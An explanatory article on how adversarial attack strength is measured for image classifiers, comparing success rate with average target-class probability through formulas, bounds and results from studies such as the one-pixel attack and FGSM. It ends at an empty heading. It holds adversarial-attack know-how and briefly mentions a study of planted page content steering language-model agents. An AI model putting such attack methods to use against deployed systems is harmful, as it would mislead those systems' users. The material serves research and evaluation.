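# Average target-class probability as a measure of adversarial strength, and how it compares with success rate

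## What do success rate and average target-class probability measure?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint to notice, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014).

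Nearly everyone who designs adversarial attacks measures their strength by success rate, which is how often the attack works. Many also report average target-class probability, which is the probability the classifier gives the target class, averaged over a set of attempts. Both measures are computed from the same model outputs, and the average is partly a finer-grained version of the success rate. How the two relate depends on which attempts are included in the average, and papers that use the same terms differ on this more than readers might expect.

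### From scores to a label

A classifier with m classes first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The classifier's label is the class with the largest pᵢ, which is always the class with the largest logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats the softmax output as a probability distribution because its values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, but this does not guarantee that predictions with a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

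In a toy example with invented numbers, a classifier gives a clean photograph logits of 4 for panda, 2 for gibbon and 1 for lemur, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. After the photograph is altered, the logits are 2.5, 4.5 and 1 and the probabilities are 0.12, 0.86 and 0.03, so the predicted label changes to gibbon. If the attacker wanted that label, gibbon is the target class, 0.86 is the target-class probability, and the logit margin (the target's logit minus the highest other logit) is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. The success rate counts this attempt only as a 1. The target-class probability retains some information about the margin, but the model's designer can change its scale without changing any label by dividing every logit by a constant called the temperature.

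### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker may change

In a targeted attack the attacker names the wrong label in advance. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, and the target class is whichever one results. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

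untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

Here x is the original input, y its true label, t the target class, and L the loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the chosen label. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. The untargeted attack changes the input to increase the loss for the true label, and the targeted attack changes it to decrease the loss for the target. With the usual cross-entropy loss, L(x, t) is −log pₜ, so the targeted attack directly optimizes the target-class probability pₜ. The success rate is computed from a yes-or-no test applied after the attack.

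The constant ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attack may make. Carlini and Wagner list the three common ways to measure the size of a change: L₀ counts the pixels that differ, L₂ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The one-step attack above uses an L∞ budget, since it changes every pixel by at most ε. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) instead limits the attack to a single pixel, which can take any colour.

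A success rate means very little without a budget, because an attacker who can change the image without limit could paste in a photograph of the target class, such as a gibbon. Some researchers therefore fix the success rate and measure how much the image must change to reach it. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) set the rate at 90% and report the smallest mean squared pixel change that achieves it.

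### One success rate and three averages

Suppose a researcher makes n attempts. For attempt i, let pᵢ now stand for the target-class probability on the altered input, and let sᵢ be 1 if the target class came out on top and 0 if it did not. Then:

- Success rate: S = (1/n) Σ sᵢ
- Full average: A = (1/n) Σ pᵢ
- Success-only average: C = Σ sᵢpᵢ / Σ sᵢ
- Failure average: F = Σ (1 − sᵢ)pᵢ / Σ (1 − sᵢ)

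Every attempt is either a success or a failure, so the sum behind A splits into two parts. The successes contribute nS·C and the failures n(1 − S)·F. Dividing by n gives

A = S·C + (1 − S)·F

(If no attempt succeeds, C has no value and its term drops out; the same goes for F if none fails.)

If four of ten attempts succeed, with target-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other six fail at 0.1 each, the success rate S is 40%. The probabilities for the four successes sum to 3.0, so their average C is 0.75. The probabilities for all ten attempts sum to 3.6, so the overall average A is 0.36. The identity gives the same value for A, since 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

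A researcher could accurately report the average confidence in this experiment as either 75% (successes only) or 36% (all attempts). The success rate alone is not enough to convert one figure into the other. Su and colleagues calculate their confidence values by dividing an accumulated probability by the success rate, which works because their total excludes failures. Dividing the full average by the success rate gives 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90, well above the true 0.75, because the numerator also includes the probability from failures.

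C also averages over a set of attempts that changes with the attack. Suppose a better attack turns two of the six failures into narrow successes at 0.5 each and leaves the other eight attempts unchanged. S rises to 60% and A to 0.44, but C falls to 0.67. The better attack looks less confident because C now includes hard cases where the old attack failed.

In the one-pixel experiments, success rate and mean confidence ranked two attacks in opposite orders on one network. Su and colleagues compared differential evolution, their search method, with random guessing at pixels and colours. The search fooled the network on 68.71% of images with a mean confidence of 79.40%, while random guessing fooled it on 49.70% with a mean confidence of 87.73%. Part of the confidence gap may arise because, for random guessing, they recorded the highest probability among 100 tries on each image. On a second network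 the two methods had almost equal confidence, and on a third the search had both a higher success rate and higher confidence.

### What papers mean by "confidence"

In the work considered here, average target-class probability more often means the mean probability of the target label over successful examples only. Su and colleagues use it this way, as does *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), which reports it alongside a target success rate. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls the same quantity "mean confidence on adversarial class". The "attack confidence" of 5 in that paper is a setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack, measured in logits, and not a probability.

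*Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition* (Green, Ergezer and Zeybey, 2024) averages the target label's softmax probability over all images, including those on which the attack failed, and calls the result targeted attack confidence. The attack uses one perturbation built to work across many views of an object. At one perturbation budget, the average was 0.73 on the images used to build the perturbation and 0.09 on unseen images. Averaging only over successes could have hidden much of this drop, because it would have excluded the unseen images on which the attack failed.

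Goodfellow and colleagues report that one network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples "with an average confidence of 97.6%". When an attack fails, the correct label has the highest probability, so a wrong label can have at most 0.5. With 10.6% failures, the average probability of a wrong label over all the examples could therefore not exceed about 0.947. The 97.6% must be an average over the successful examples only, or an average over all the examples of the predicted label's probability, whether or not that label was correct.

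When an untargeted attack fails, it produces no wrong label, so an average over all attempts needs a convention for which probability to record. The probability of the highest-scoring wrong label would be a natural choice. Many untargeted studies avoid the problem by measuring how far the probability of the true class falls. Green and colleagues, for example, found that on unseen images the mean probability of the true label dropped from about 0.51 without an attack to 0.078 at their smallest budget, which they judge low enough to deceive the classifier.

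If an attack lowers the true label's probability to 8%, the image is probably misclassified in most cases, but we can't be sure from that probability alone, because the true label could in principle still rank first. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Su and colleagues report a mean probability of only 22.91% for the top-ranked labels in their successful attacks, and with so many classes a label can rank first with a much lower probability. We also can't tell from a fall in the true label's probability whether the lost share went to one wrong label or to hundreds.

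The true-class probability can also be averaged over two different sets of images. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) defines an "average confidence of true class" and an "average confidence of adversarial class", both over misclassified examples only. Green and colleagues average the true-class probability over every image.

### Which inputs count as attempts

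A researcher must also choose the denominator of the success rate. Classifiers misclassify some inputs even without an attack, and the researcher has to decide whether to include those inputs.

Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 400 of those 800. The success rate is 50% over the images the model originally labeled correctly. It is 60% over all 1,000 images if any wrong label counts as a success, because the 200 original mistakes are also counted. An attack that changed nothing would score 0% by the first measure and 20% by the second.

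Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the first count to separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors. With this count, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times (1 − S), which here is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know about the systems they attack, warns that the plain success rate can overstate the strength of attacks on models that already perform poorly. It recommends putting unaltered inputs through the same test and treating the result as a floor.

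Papers define "fooling rate" differently. In *SAIPAS*, a study of attacks on radar image recognition, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) treat "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as one measure, and count only inputs that the model first classified correctly. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) define fooling rate as the share of all images whose predicted label changed, whether or not the first prediction was correct.

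The one-pixel work used both kinds of sample. The 68.71% success rate came from a noisy version of the CIFAR-10 image set, including images the network had misclassified. On the original set, restricted to correctly classified images, the rate for the same type of network was about 22.6%. The drop can't be attributed to the choice of sample alone, because Su and colleagues also reduced the search effort and modified the network slightly, and the cleaner images were harder to attack. In the first experiment, they treated the network's own prediction as the true label, so its existing mistakes did not count as successes, but images that a network misclassifies may well be easy to push into another class.

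Few targeted attacks succeed just because the image was already misclassified, since the wrong class is rarely the one the attacker wants. A and C should still be computed from the same attempts as S, because otherwise the identity linking them fails.

### Which wrong label is the target

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three ways of choosing a target. In the average case, they draw it at random from the incorrect labels. In the best case, they attack every incorrect label and report the easiest, and in the worst case they report the hardest. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so there they attack 100 random targets instead of every incorrect label, and the worst case is the hardest of those 100.

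The choice of target class affects the results considerably. Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel could often make a classifier label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested the effect more systematically, with five attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. They used language models and a lexical database to pick the label closest in meaning to the true one, or the most distant. Mean targeted success ranged from 0.46 to 0.56 for the closest labels and from 0.39 to 0.44 for the most distant, depending on which tool measured closeness. The fooling rate, which measures how often an attack changes the original label to any other, stayed near 0.8 in both conditions.

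A harder target lowers S and, through the identity, usually lowers A. Its effect on C is less predictable, because the attempts that still succeed may be the ones where the classifier was easiest to push toward the target class.

An untargeted result can be the best case of several targeted attacks. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Su and colleagues ran a separate attack on each image for each of the nine wrong classes and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine worked. The same runs gave a targeted success rate of 19.82% and an untargeted rate of 68.71%. If the nine attacks on each image had been independent, the untargeted rate would have been about 86%, so the successes must have been concentrated on images that were vulnerable to attacks toward several classes.

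Untargeted attacks do not spread their outcomes evenly across classes either. *Almost for Free* (2026), which uses simple image filters to make adversarial examples, lists the labels that its untargeted attack produced on an ImageNet classifier. Under the tighter of two limits on visible change, 39.1% of the successes were classified as "window screen", compared with about 0.1% if they were spread evenly over a thousand classes. An average target-class probability from that experiment would depend heavily on how the classifier scores that one label.

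## Why do researchers report confidence alongside success rate?

Researchers reported both numbers in some of the earliest work on adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that such examples make a model give "an incorrect answer with high confidence", so they set out to explain the confidence as well as the error. They attacked several classifiers with the fast gradient sign method and reported both the error rate, which later papers call the success rate, and the average confidence.

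| Model | Dataset | L∞ budget | Error rate | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

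MNIST contains handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range. The CIFAR-10 budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values. The shallow softmax classifier has one layer of weights, while the maxout networks are deep. Adversarial training means training on attacked images with their correct labels.

Error rate and confidence rank the models differently. The shallow softmax classifier had the highest error rate but only the fourth-highest confidence. The adversarially trained network had the lowest error rate but the third-highest confidence. Adversarial training had cut its error rate to a fifth of what it was, but the paper describes the remaining mistakes as "still highly confident". Two control networks, trained on random noise of the same size, erred on 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples, with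 confidence of 97.3% and 97.8%, so training on noise changed neither number much.

High confidence also fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why the attack works. Suppose a class's score is a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight raises the score by ε·m·n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.25 and an invented m of 0.05, the score rises by 9.8. If ten classes were tied before the change and the other nine scores stayed the same, softmax would now give this class a probability above 0.999. The small changes add up, and the input ends up well past the point where the label flips. The researchers saw roughly this pattern when they increased ε on one MNIST digit. The maxout network's logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε.

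### Why an RBF network counted as immune

Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", meaning that these networks have low confidence when an attack fools them. Their RBF network misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images.

RBF stands for radial basis function, a function of the distance between the input x and a stored centre μ. The authors give it as

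p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀ β (x − μ))

where β must make the exponent negative away from the centre if p is to be a probability. The score is 1 at the centre and falls towards zero with distance. An altered image that lies far from every centre therefore gets a low score for every class. The network still has to name one of them, and often names the wrong one, but the low score is a warning. That helps only if the system using the network declines to act on low scores.

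The RBF network's 1.2% is on a different scale from the softmax confidence figures. A ten-class softmax always gives its top class at least 10%, because its ten probabilities sum to one. The RBF network scores each class separately, and its scores need not sum to one. If the winning class scored 0.012 and the other nine scored 0.001 each, dividing by the total would raise the winner's score to 57%. If the other nine scored 0.010 each, it would rise to only about 12%. The fall from 60.6% to 1.2% within the RBF network is informative, but the gap between its 1.2% and the softmax classifier's 79.3% partly reflects the different ways the two models compute scores.

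Attempts to build a competitive classifier that kept this low confidence under attack failed. RBF units generalize poorly, and the deeper RBF networks that resisted the attack had high error even on their training data.

### What confidence adds to a success rate

Researchers report confidence partly because a success rate counts a near-tie and a firm error alike. If the winning class has probability p, no other class can have more than 1 − p, so the logit margin is at least ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.9 guarantees a margin of about 2.2. Low probabilities are harder to interpret. With many classes, a winner at 0.40 might have a runner-up at 0.39, which is a near-tie, or at 0.01, which gives a margin of about 3.7. A middling average can also combine firm errors with near-ties.

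*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that 14 models tended to label attacked images more confidently than clean ones under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps within its budget. This suggests that the attacks didn't usually produce near-ties, which would tend to make the labels less confident. The researchers tried to detect attacked images by their low top probability, and measured how often a random clean image had a higher top probability than a random attacked one, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255, so at the largest budget the attacked image had the more confident label about 98% of the time.

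Confidence can also distinguish attacks whose success rates are all close to 100%. In *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, researchers attacked 100 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. Six attacks succeeded on every image, and their average confidence on successful images ranged from 0.81 to 0.9999. The table also includes a seventh attack, which succeeded on 99 images, and shows how many images the classifier labelled correctly again after a median filter replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

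| Attack | Wrong label sought | Success rate | Success-only average | Correct again after 2×2 median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | Any | 99% | 0.641 | 22% |
| Iterative gradient sign | Any | 100% | 0.997 | 28% |
| Iterative gradient sign | Likeliest | 100% | 0.9999 | 37% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | Likeliest | 100% | 0.985 | 68% |
| Carlini–Wagner L₀ | Likeliest | 100% | 0.970 | 84% |
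| Carlini–Wagner L₂ | Likeliest | 100% | 0.907 | 74% |
| Carlini–Wagner L₀ | Least likely | 100% | 0.806 | 85% |

Some of these differences may come from when each attack stops. In *IAP* (2025), a study of adversarial patches, the attack keeps adjusting a patch until the target class reaches a probability of 0.9 or 1,000 iterations have passed. The average probability among patches that reach 0.9 would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of that threshold.

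When an attack's success rate is near 0%, average confidence over its successes is based on few cases. One targeted attack in the cross-layer study never produced its target, so the researchers reported its confidence as "N/A". An average of the target's probability over all cases would still have shown any increase.

Failed attacks can still have measurable effects. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies attacks meant to lower the confidence that language models state in words. When an attack left the answer unchanged, stated confidence still fell, but by less than it did across all affected examples. These attempts would all count as zero in a success rate. Stated confidence differs from softmax probability, though, and the two may not change together.

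Another reason is that a more confident error might survive more disturbance, because the disturbance has a larger margin to undo. The median-filter column gives this some support. Among the six attacks with 100% success, the filter restored 28% to 68% of the images for the three most confident, and 74% to 85% for the other three. But the one-step attack had the lowest confidence in the table, and the filter restored fewer of its images than for any other attack. The kind of change probably matters a great deal. A median filter is good at removing isolated odd pixels, and an L₀ attack changes only a few pixels, while the one-step attack shifts every pixel. Seven attacks on one classifier are too few to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the perturbation's shape.

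Confidence matters most directly when another part of a system acts on it. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tests models that choose an action after reading a page in which an attacker has planted content. The paper reports how often the model chose the attacker's action. For cases the model handled correctly without the planted content, it also separates wrong actions below a confidence threshold, which a filter would reject, from wrong actions above it.

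*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) combines success and confidence in one rate, the share of cases in which an attack makes a language model give a wrong answer with confidence above a threshold. On cybersecurity cases that each model had first answered correctly, the rate was 75.6% (418 of 553) for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 67.2% (390 of 580) for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The denominator includes failed attacks, so the rate stays the same if one of them instead produces a wrong answer with confidence just below the threshold.

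### How the measure became standard

Evaluation frameworks call the success-only average "average confidence of adversarial class". Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) include it among the 23 measures in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* because confidence "gives further indications of model robustness". They complain that most evaluations rely on simple measures such as success rate and accuracy. Several of their other measures come from an earlier platform, DEEPSEC. Carlini (2019) judged that platform's results "fundamentally flawed and misleading" in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*.

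Guo and colleagues found that when an attack succeeded against models with standard adversarial training, the models still gave high probability to the wrong class and low probability to the true one. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier result, in which an adversarially trained network had an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial examples it misclassified. Guo and colleagues' framework also measures the gap between the highest and second-highest class probabilities, which it calls "noise tolerance estimation". This gap is a more direct test for near-ties than the highest probability alone.

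Software libraries made the average easy to report. MindArmour, Huawei's library for testing models against attacks, includes a function for the average confidence of the adversarial class (*Source code for mindarmour.evaluations.attack_evaluation*, 2019). The comment on it reads "The higher, the more successful the attack is", and the function for the misclassification rate has the same comment. In the documentation's example, the attack changes the labels of two of the three inputs. The model gives its two wrong predictions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so the misclassification rate is 67% and the average confidence is 0.85. The average excludes the third input, where the attack failed.

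The comment holds for the misclassification rate but not for the success-only average, which can fall when an attack gains a few narrow successes. The function also returns 0 when no attempt succeeds, though Goodfellow and colleagues had called the average undefined in that case. A user who averages three MindArmour results of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 gets 0.57, even though the third run had no successes to average. For average perturbation size, the library returns −1 when there are no successes, which is much harder to mistake for a result.

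By 2023, researchers were reporting success rate and confidence together as headline results. In *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) report an average fooling ratio of 0.74 and an adversarial confidence of 0.78. They designed the attack to produce high confidence, so the second figure partly measures whether the optimization worked. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) instead measures the average drop in confidence, which it reports alongside the success rate and the change in calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

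Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, call the target label's probability "a standard indicator of attack strength". Their attack starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, and keeps a change only if it raises the target's probability. They compared it with two older methods that evolve whole images. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, with 50,000 queries per target for each method, the numbers were:

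| Method | Fooling success rate | Median target-class probability |
|---|---|---|
| SPOOF | 96.04% | 98.02% |
| Evolved patterns | 97.12% | 81.82% |
| Evolved pixels | 96.44% | 79.51% |

SPOOF had the lowest success rate of the three and by far the highest confidence. A reader who saw only the success rates would conclude that the methods were about equally strong.

The confidence column gives the median over all thousand target classes, including the failures, rather than the mean, so a few failures barely change it. When Gupta and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 to recognize fooling images, the evolved-pixel method's success rate fell to 35.40% and its median confidence to 2.60%. Because the method failed on nearly two-thirds of the targets, the median target was almost certainly a failure. The 2.60% is therefore a poor indication of how confident the classifier was on the 35.40% of targets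 where the method still worked.

### Target confidence as a way to study a network

Confidence also helps researchers learn which visual features a network associates with a class. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to make patches with recognizable features, such as coloured circles. They adjusted the generator's internal values so that a patch would raise the target class's probability wherever it appeared in an image. To compare methods of making patches, they generated 250 with each and measured each patch's mean target-class probability over 100 images. The mean includes every image, so it reflects increases in the target's probability even where another label still ranks first.

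The comparison needed a baseline because a patch might work just by showing the target class. When Casper and colleagues used ordinary photographs of the target class as patches, the mean target-class probability was only 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for an even spread over ImageNet's thousand classes. That mean could reflect a single success at 0.9 in 375 attempts or a slight rise in all of them. Either way, it is an adequate baseline because it shows that a small picture of the target rarely raises the probability much.

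The researchers also selected patches by confidence, taking the ten with the highest mean target-class probability from 100 new patches. They printed these and photographed each beside nine objects. The mean target-class probability in the photographs was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so it varied widely between photographs.

A high average shows that a patch works, but not which part of it the network responds to. Casper and colleagues looked for features in the patches that resembled real objects, then pasted photographs of those objects into new images. Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles that resembled traffic lights. The network labelled one photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, then as a fly with 97% confidence after the researchers pasted in a traffic light. The probability of "fly" can't have been above 45% beforehand, so it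 rose by at least 52 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the network associates the pasted object with the target class, but weaker evidence of how often that association matters. For each pair of classes, the researchers displayed the six images, out of fifty, in which the object raised the target's probability most. They also tried up to ten natural objects for most pairs. The association depends on the rest of the image too. The patches that made the network classify traffic lights as flies looked different from those that made it classify bees as flies. A rise in target confidence therefore shows that the network associates a feature with the class in a particular setting, and the same feature may have little effect in another.

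## How much does the average tell you about the success rate?

A high full average guarantees a high success rate, and a very low one can rule out a high success rate. Most values in between are compatible with almost any success rate, especially when the classifier has many classes. The success-only average is even less informative because it leaves out the failures, so the same value can occur with almost any success rate above zero.

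### Bounds on the success rate

In a classifier with K classes, the target class has a probability of at least 1/K when an attempt succeeds and at most 1/2 when it fails. The lower bound holds because the most probable class always gets at least an even share.

For a given success rate, A is therefore highest if every success has a probability of 1 and every failure has 1/2. In that case A = S + (1 − S)/2, which rearranges to S = 2A − 1. A is lowest if every success has a probability of only 1/K and every failure has 0. In that case A = S/K, so S = K·A. Every set of attempts falls between these extremes:

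max(0, 2A − 1) ≤ S ≤ min(1, K·A)

| Full average A | Possible S, 2 classes | Possible S, 10 classes | Possible S, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0–2% | 0–10% | 0–100% |
| 0.05 | 0–10% | 0–50% | 0–100% |
| 0.40 | 0–80% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 0.75 | 50–100% | 50–100% | 50–100% |
| 0.97 | 94–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% |

The lower bound is the same for any number of classes and is informative only when A exceeds 0.5. The upper bound weakens quickly as K grows. With 1,000 classes, it rules out any success rates only when A is below 0.001, the probability the target would get if the classifier spread its probability evenly.

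A middling average, such as 0.40 with 1,000 classes, is compatible with a success rate of either 0% or 100%. The attack never succeeds if the classifier gives the target 0.40 and the true class 0.60 on every image, but it always succeeds if the other 0.60 is spread thinly over the remaining 999 classes. Green and colleagues' average of 0.73 on the images used to build their perturbation guarantees a success rate of at least 46%, while their average of 0.09 on unseen images could occur without any successes.

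The bounds describe the worst case. For a particular attack, the identity A = S·C + (1 − S)·F rearranges to

A − S = (1 − S)·F − S·(1 − C)

Near-misses raise A relative to S, and successes with low probabilities lower it. In the earlier example with ten attempts, S is 0.40. The failures add 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the successes fall short of 1 by enough to subtract 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so A is 0.40 + 0.06 − 0.10 = 0.36. If an attack's successes all have probabilities near 1 and its failures near 0, A and S are almost equal, and reporting both adds little.

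Knowing C as well as A narrows the possible range of S. Failures contribute at least zero to A, so S·C can't exceed A, and S is at most A/C. When A is above 0.5, S is at least (A − 0.5)/(C − 0.5). For example, if A is 0.80, S could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, but if C is also known to be 0.90, S must be between 75% and 89%.

### The average as an area under a curve

The full average also has an exact interpretation in terms of thresholds. Pick a threshold t between 0 and 1, and let G(t) be the share of attempts whose target-class probability exceeds it. If you plot G against t, the area under the curve is A:

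A = ∫₀¹ G(t) dt

An attempt with a probability of 0.7 exceeds every threshold below 0.7 and none above it, so it adds a strip of length 0.7 and height 1/n to the area. Adding the strips for all n attempts gives (1/n) Σ pᵢ, which is A.

In the example, the four successes had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the six failures had 0.1 each. All ten attempts exceed any threshold below 0.1, which gives an area of 0.10. Four of the ten exceed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The share of attempts above the threshold drops to 30%, 20% and 10% over the next three intervals of 0.1, which add 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The total is 0.36.

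A is therefore a success rate averaged over every possible threshold, with equal weight on each. To find the success rate at one threshold, you need G at that threshold. Ten attempts with a target-class probability of exactly 0.36 would give the same A, but none would exceed 0.5, compared with four in the example.

S usually isn't a point on this curve, because whether the target ranks first also depends on the runner-up's probability. With two classes, the target ranks first when its probability exceeds 1/2, so S equals G(1/2) apart from ties. With more classes, S is at least G(1/2), because a class with more than half the probability must rank first. G(1/2) is always at least 2A − 1, so it gives a lower bound on S at least as tight as the one from A.

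### Why a stronger attack can have a lower success-only average

C can fall when an attack starts to succeed on harder inputs, as the ten-attempt example showed. If a second attack repeats the four successes and adds four on harder inputs at 0.55 each, S doubles from 40% to 80% and A rises from 0.36 to 0.54, but C falls from 0.75 to (4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.55)/8 = 0.65.

Comparing the two attacks only on the images where both succeeded would remove the problem, since both average 0.75 on those images. Succeeding on fewer images can also raise C. An attack that succeeded only on its best image would have a higher C than either of these two.

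Papers rarely publish the individual probabilities, but their summary figures are enough for a rough check. Suppose that a second attack repeats all of the first attack's successes with the same average confidence. Its extra successes must then have an average probability of

c = (S₂C₂ − S₁C₁) / (S₂ − S₁)

In the example, this gives (0.8 × 0.65 − 0.4 × 0.75)/0.4 = 0.55, which is the correct value. If c is below 1/K or above 1, the extra successes can't account for the whole change in C.

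### The one-pixel study

Su and colleagues compared evolutionary search with random guessing on three CIFAR-10 networks, each with ten classes. The evolutionary search starts with 400 candidates, each a pixel position and a new colour. Each round combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and each new one replaces its counterpart if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search runs for up to 100 rounds and needs only the network's output probabilities.

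The last column below applies the check, with random guessing as the first attack.

| Network | Search: S | Search: C | Random: S | Random: C | Implied average for the extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 79.40% | 49.70% | 87.73% | 58% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 75.02% | 41.72% | 75.83% | 74% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% | 15.57% | 59.90% | 67% |

Selection could explain the AllConv result. If the search matched random guessing on the easy images and fooled another 19% of images at about 58% confidence, it would produce these figures. Selection doesn't explain the VGG16 result, because the extra successes would need higher confidence than those random guessing found. Harder images should give lower confidence, so the search probably reached higher probabilities on some of the images that both methods fooled.

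The two methods also stop differently. The search stops once the target class passes 50%, so its confidence depends on how far above 50% the last round went. Random guessing makes 100 tries and keeps the best, which raises the average most on images with many vulnerable pixels. It fooled about half the images on AllConv, so there were probably often several successes to choose from. It fooled far fewer on VGG16, where its average confidence was also lowest.

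The two averages may also count different things. The study defines the search's confidence as the average over every success among its nine targeted attacks on each image. An image that the search could move to three classes therefore counts three times, including its weaker results. On AllConv, 19.82% of the targeted attacks succeeded, or about 2.6 for each image that the search fooled. Random guessing contributes only one probability per image. The last column of the table treats both figures as averages over images, so it is only approximate.

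The paper is also unclear about how many tries random guessing had. Su and colleagues describe it as 100 tries per image, but they also write that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If random guessing had only 100 tries, some of evolutionary search's advantage in success rate comes from trying many more pixels. The study doesn't separate these explanations, so we can't tell from its figures whether evolutionary search produces less confident errors than random guessing on the same images.

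On AllConv, letting the attack change three pixels instead of one raised targeted success from 19.82% to 40.57%, while confidence (C) stayed at about 79%. The part of the full average that comes from successes, S·C, therefore doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. If the original successes kept their confidence, the new ones also averaged about 79%. But the search stopped at a target-class probability of 50% in both cases, so it couldn't use the extra pixels to make easy successes more confident. A five-pixel attack had a targeted success rate of 44.00% and a C of 77.09%, but this result is labelled AllConv in the text and Network in Network in the table's caption, so it can't safely be compared with the other two.

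S and C sometimes fall together. On the original CIFAR-10 images, which are cleaner, direct untargeted attacks gave these results:

| Network | S, noisy images | S, original images | C, noisy images | C, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 22.60% | 79.40% | 56.57% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% | 75.02% | 60.08% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | 65.25% | 53.58% |

C fell on all three networks, although it should have risen as the attack lost its harder cases if selection were the only influence. It probably fell because the networks were more confident about the clean images, so even the successful attacks finished closer to the boundary. The experiments also differed in how they chose images and ran the attack.

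Selection can't be the whole explanation for the difference in confidence between two earlier attacks on Network in Network. A local search that changed about 33 pixels had a success rate of 97.89% and a confidence of 72%, while the fast gradient sign method had a success rate of 93.67% and a confidence of 93%. If both attacks had been equally confident on the images they both fooled, the local search's extra successes would need a negative average probability, which is impossible. The local search must therefore have been less confident on those shared images, unless the two attacks were tested on different networks or images.

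For ImageNet, the study gives two confidence figures. The abstract and results table give 22.91%, while the discussion gives 5.53% and describes the output as almost uniform. 22.91% is more likely to be the intended figure, since it appears more often, and 5.53% may be left over from an earlier draft. Neither is close to uniform, which would be 0.1% with a thousand classes. Su and colleagues attribute the low confidence to the attack lowering the true label's probability without favouring any particular wrong label. The average also covers only about 24 images (16.04% of 150).

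### Models that sample their output

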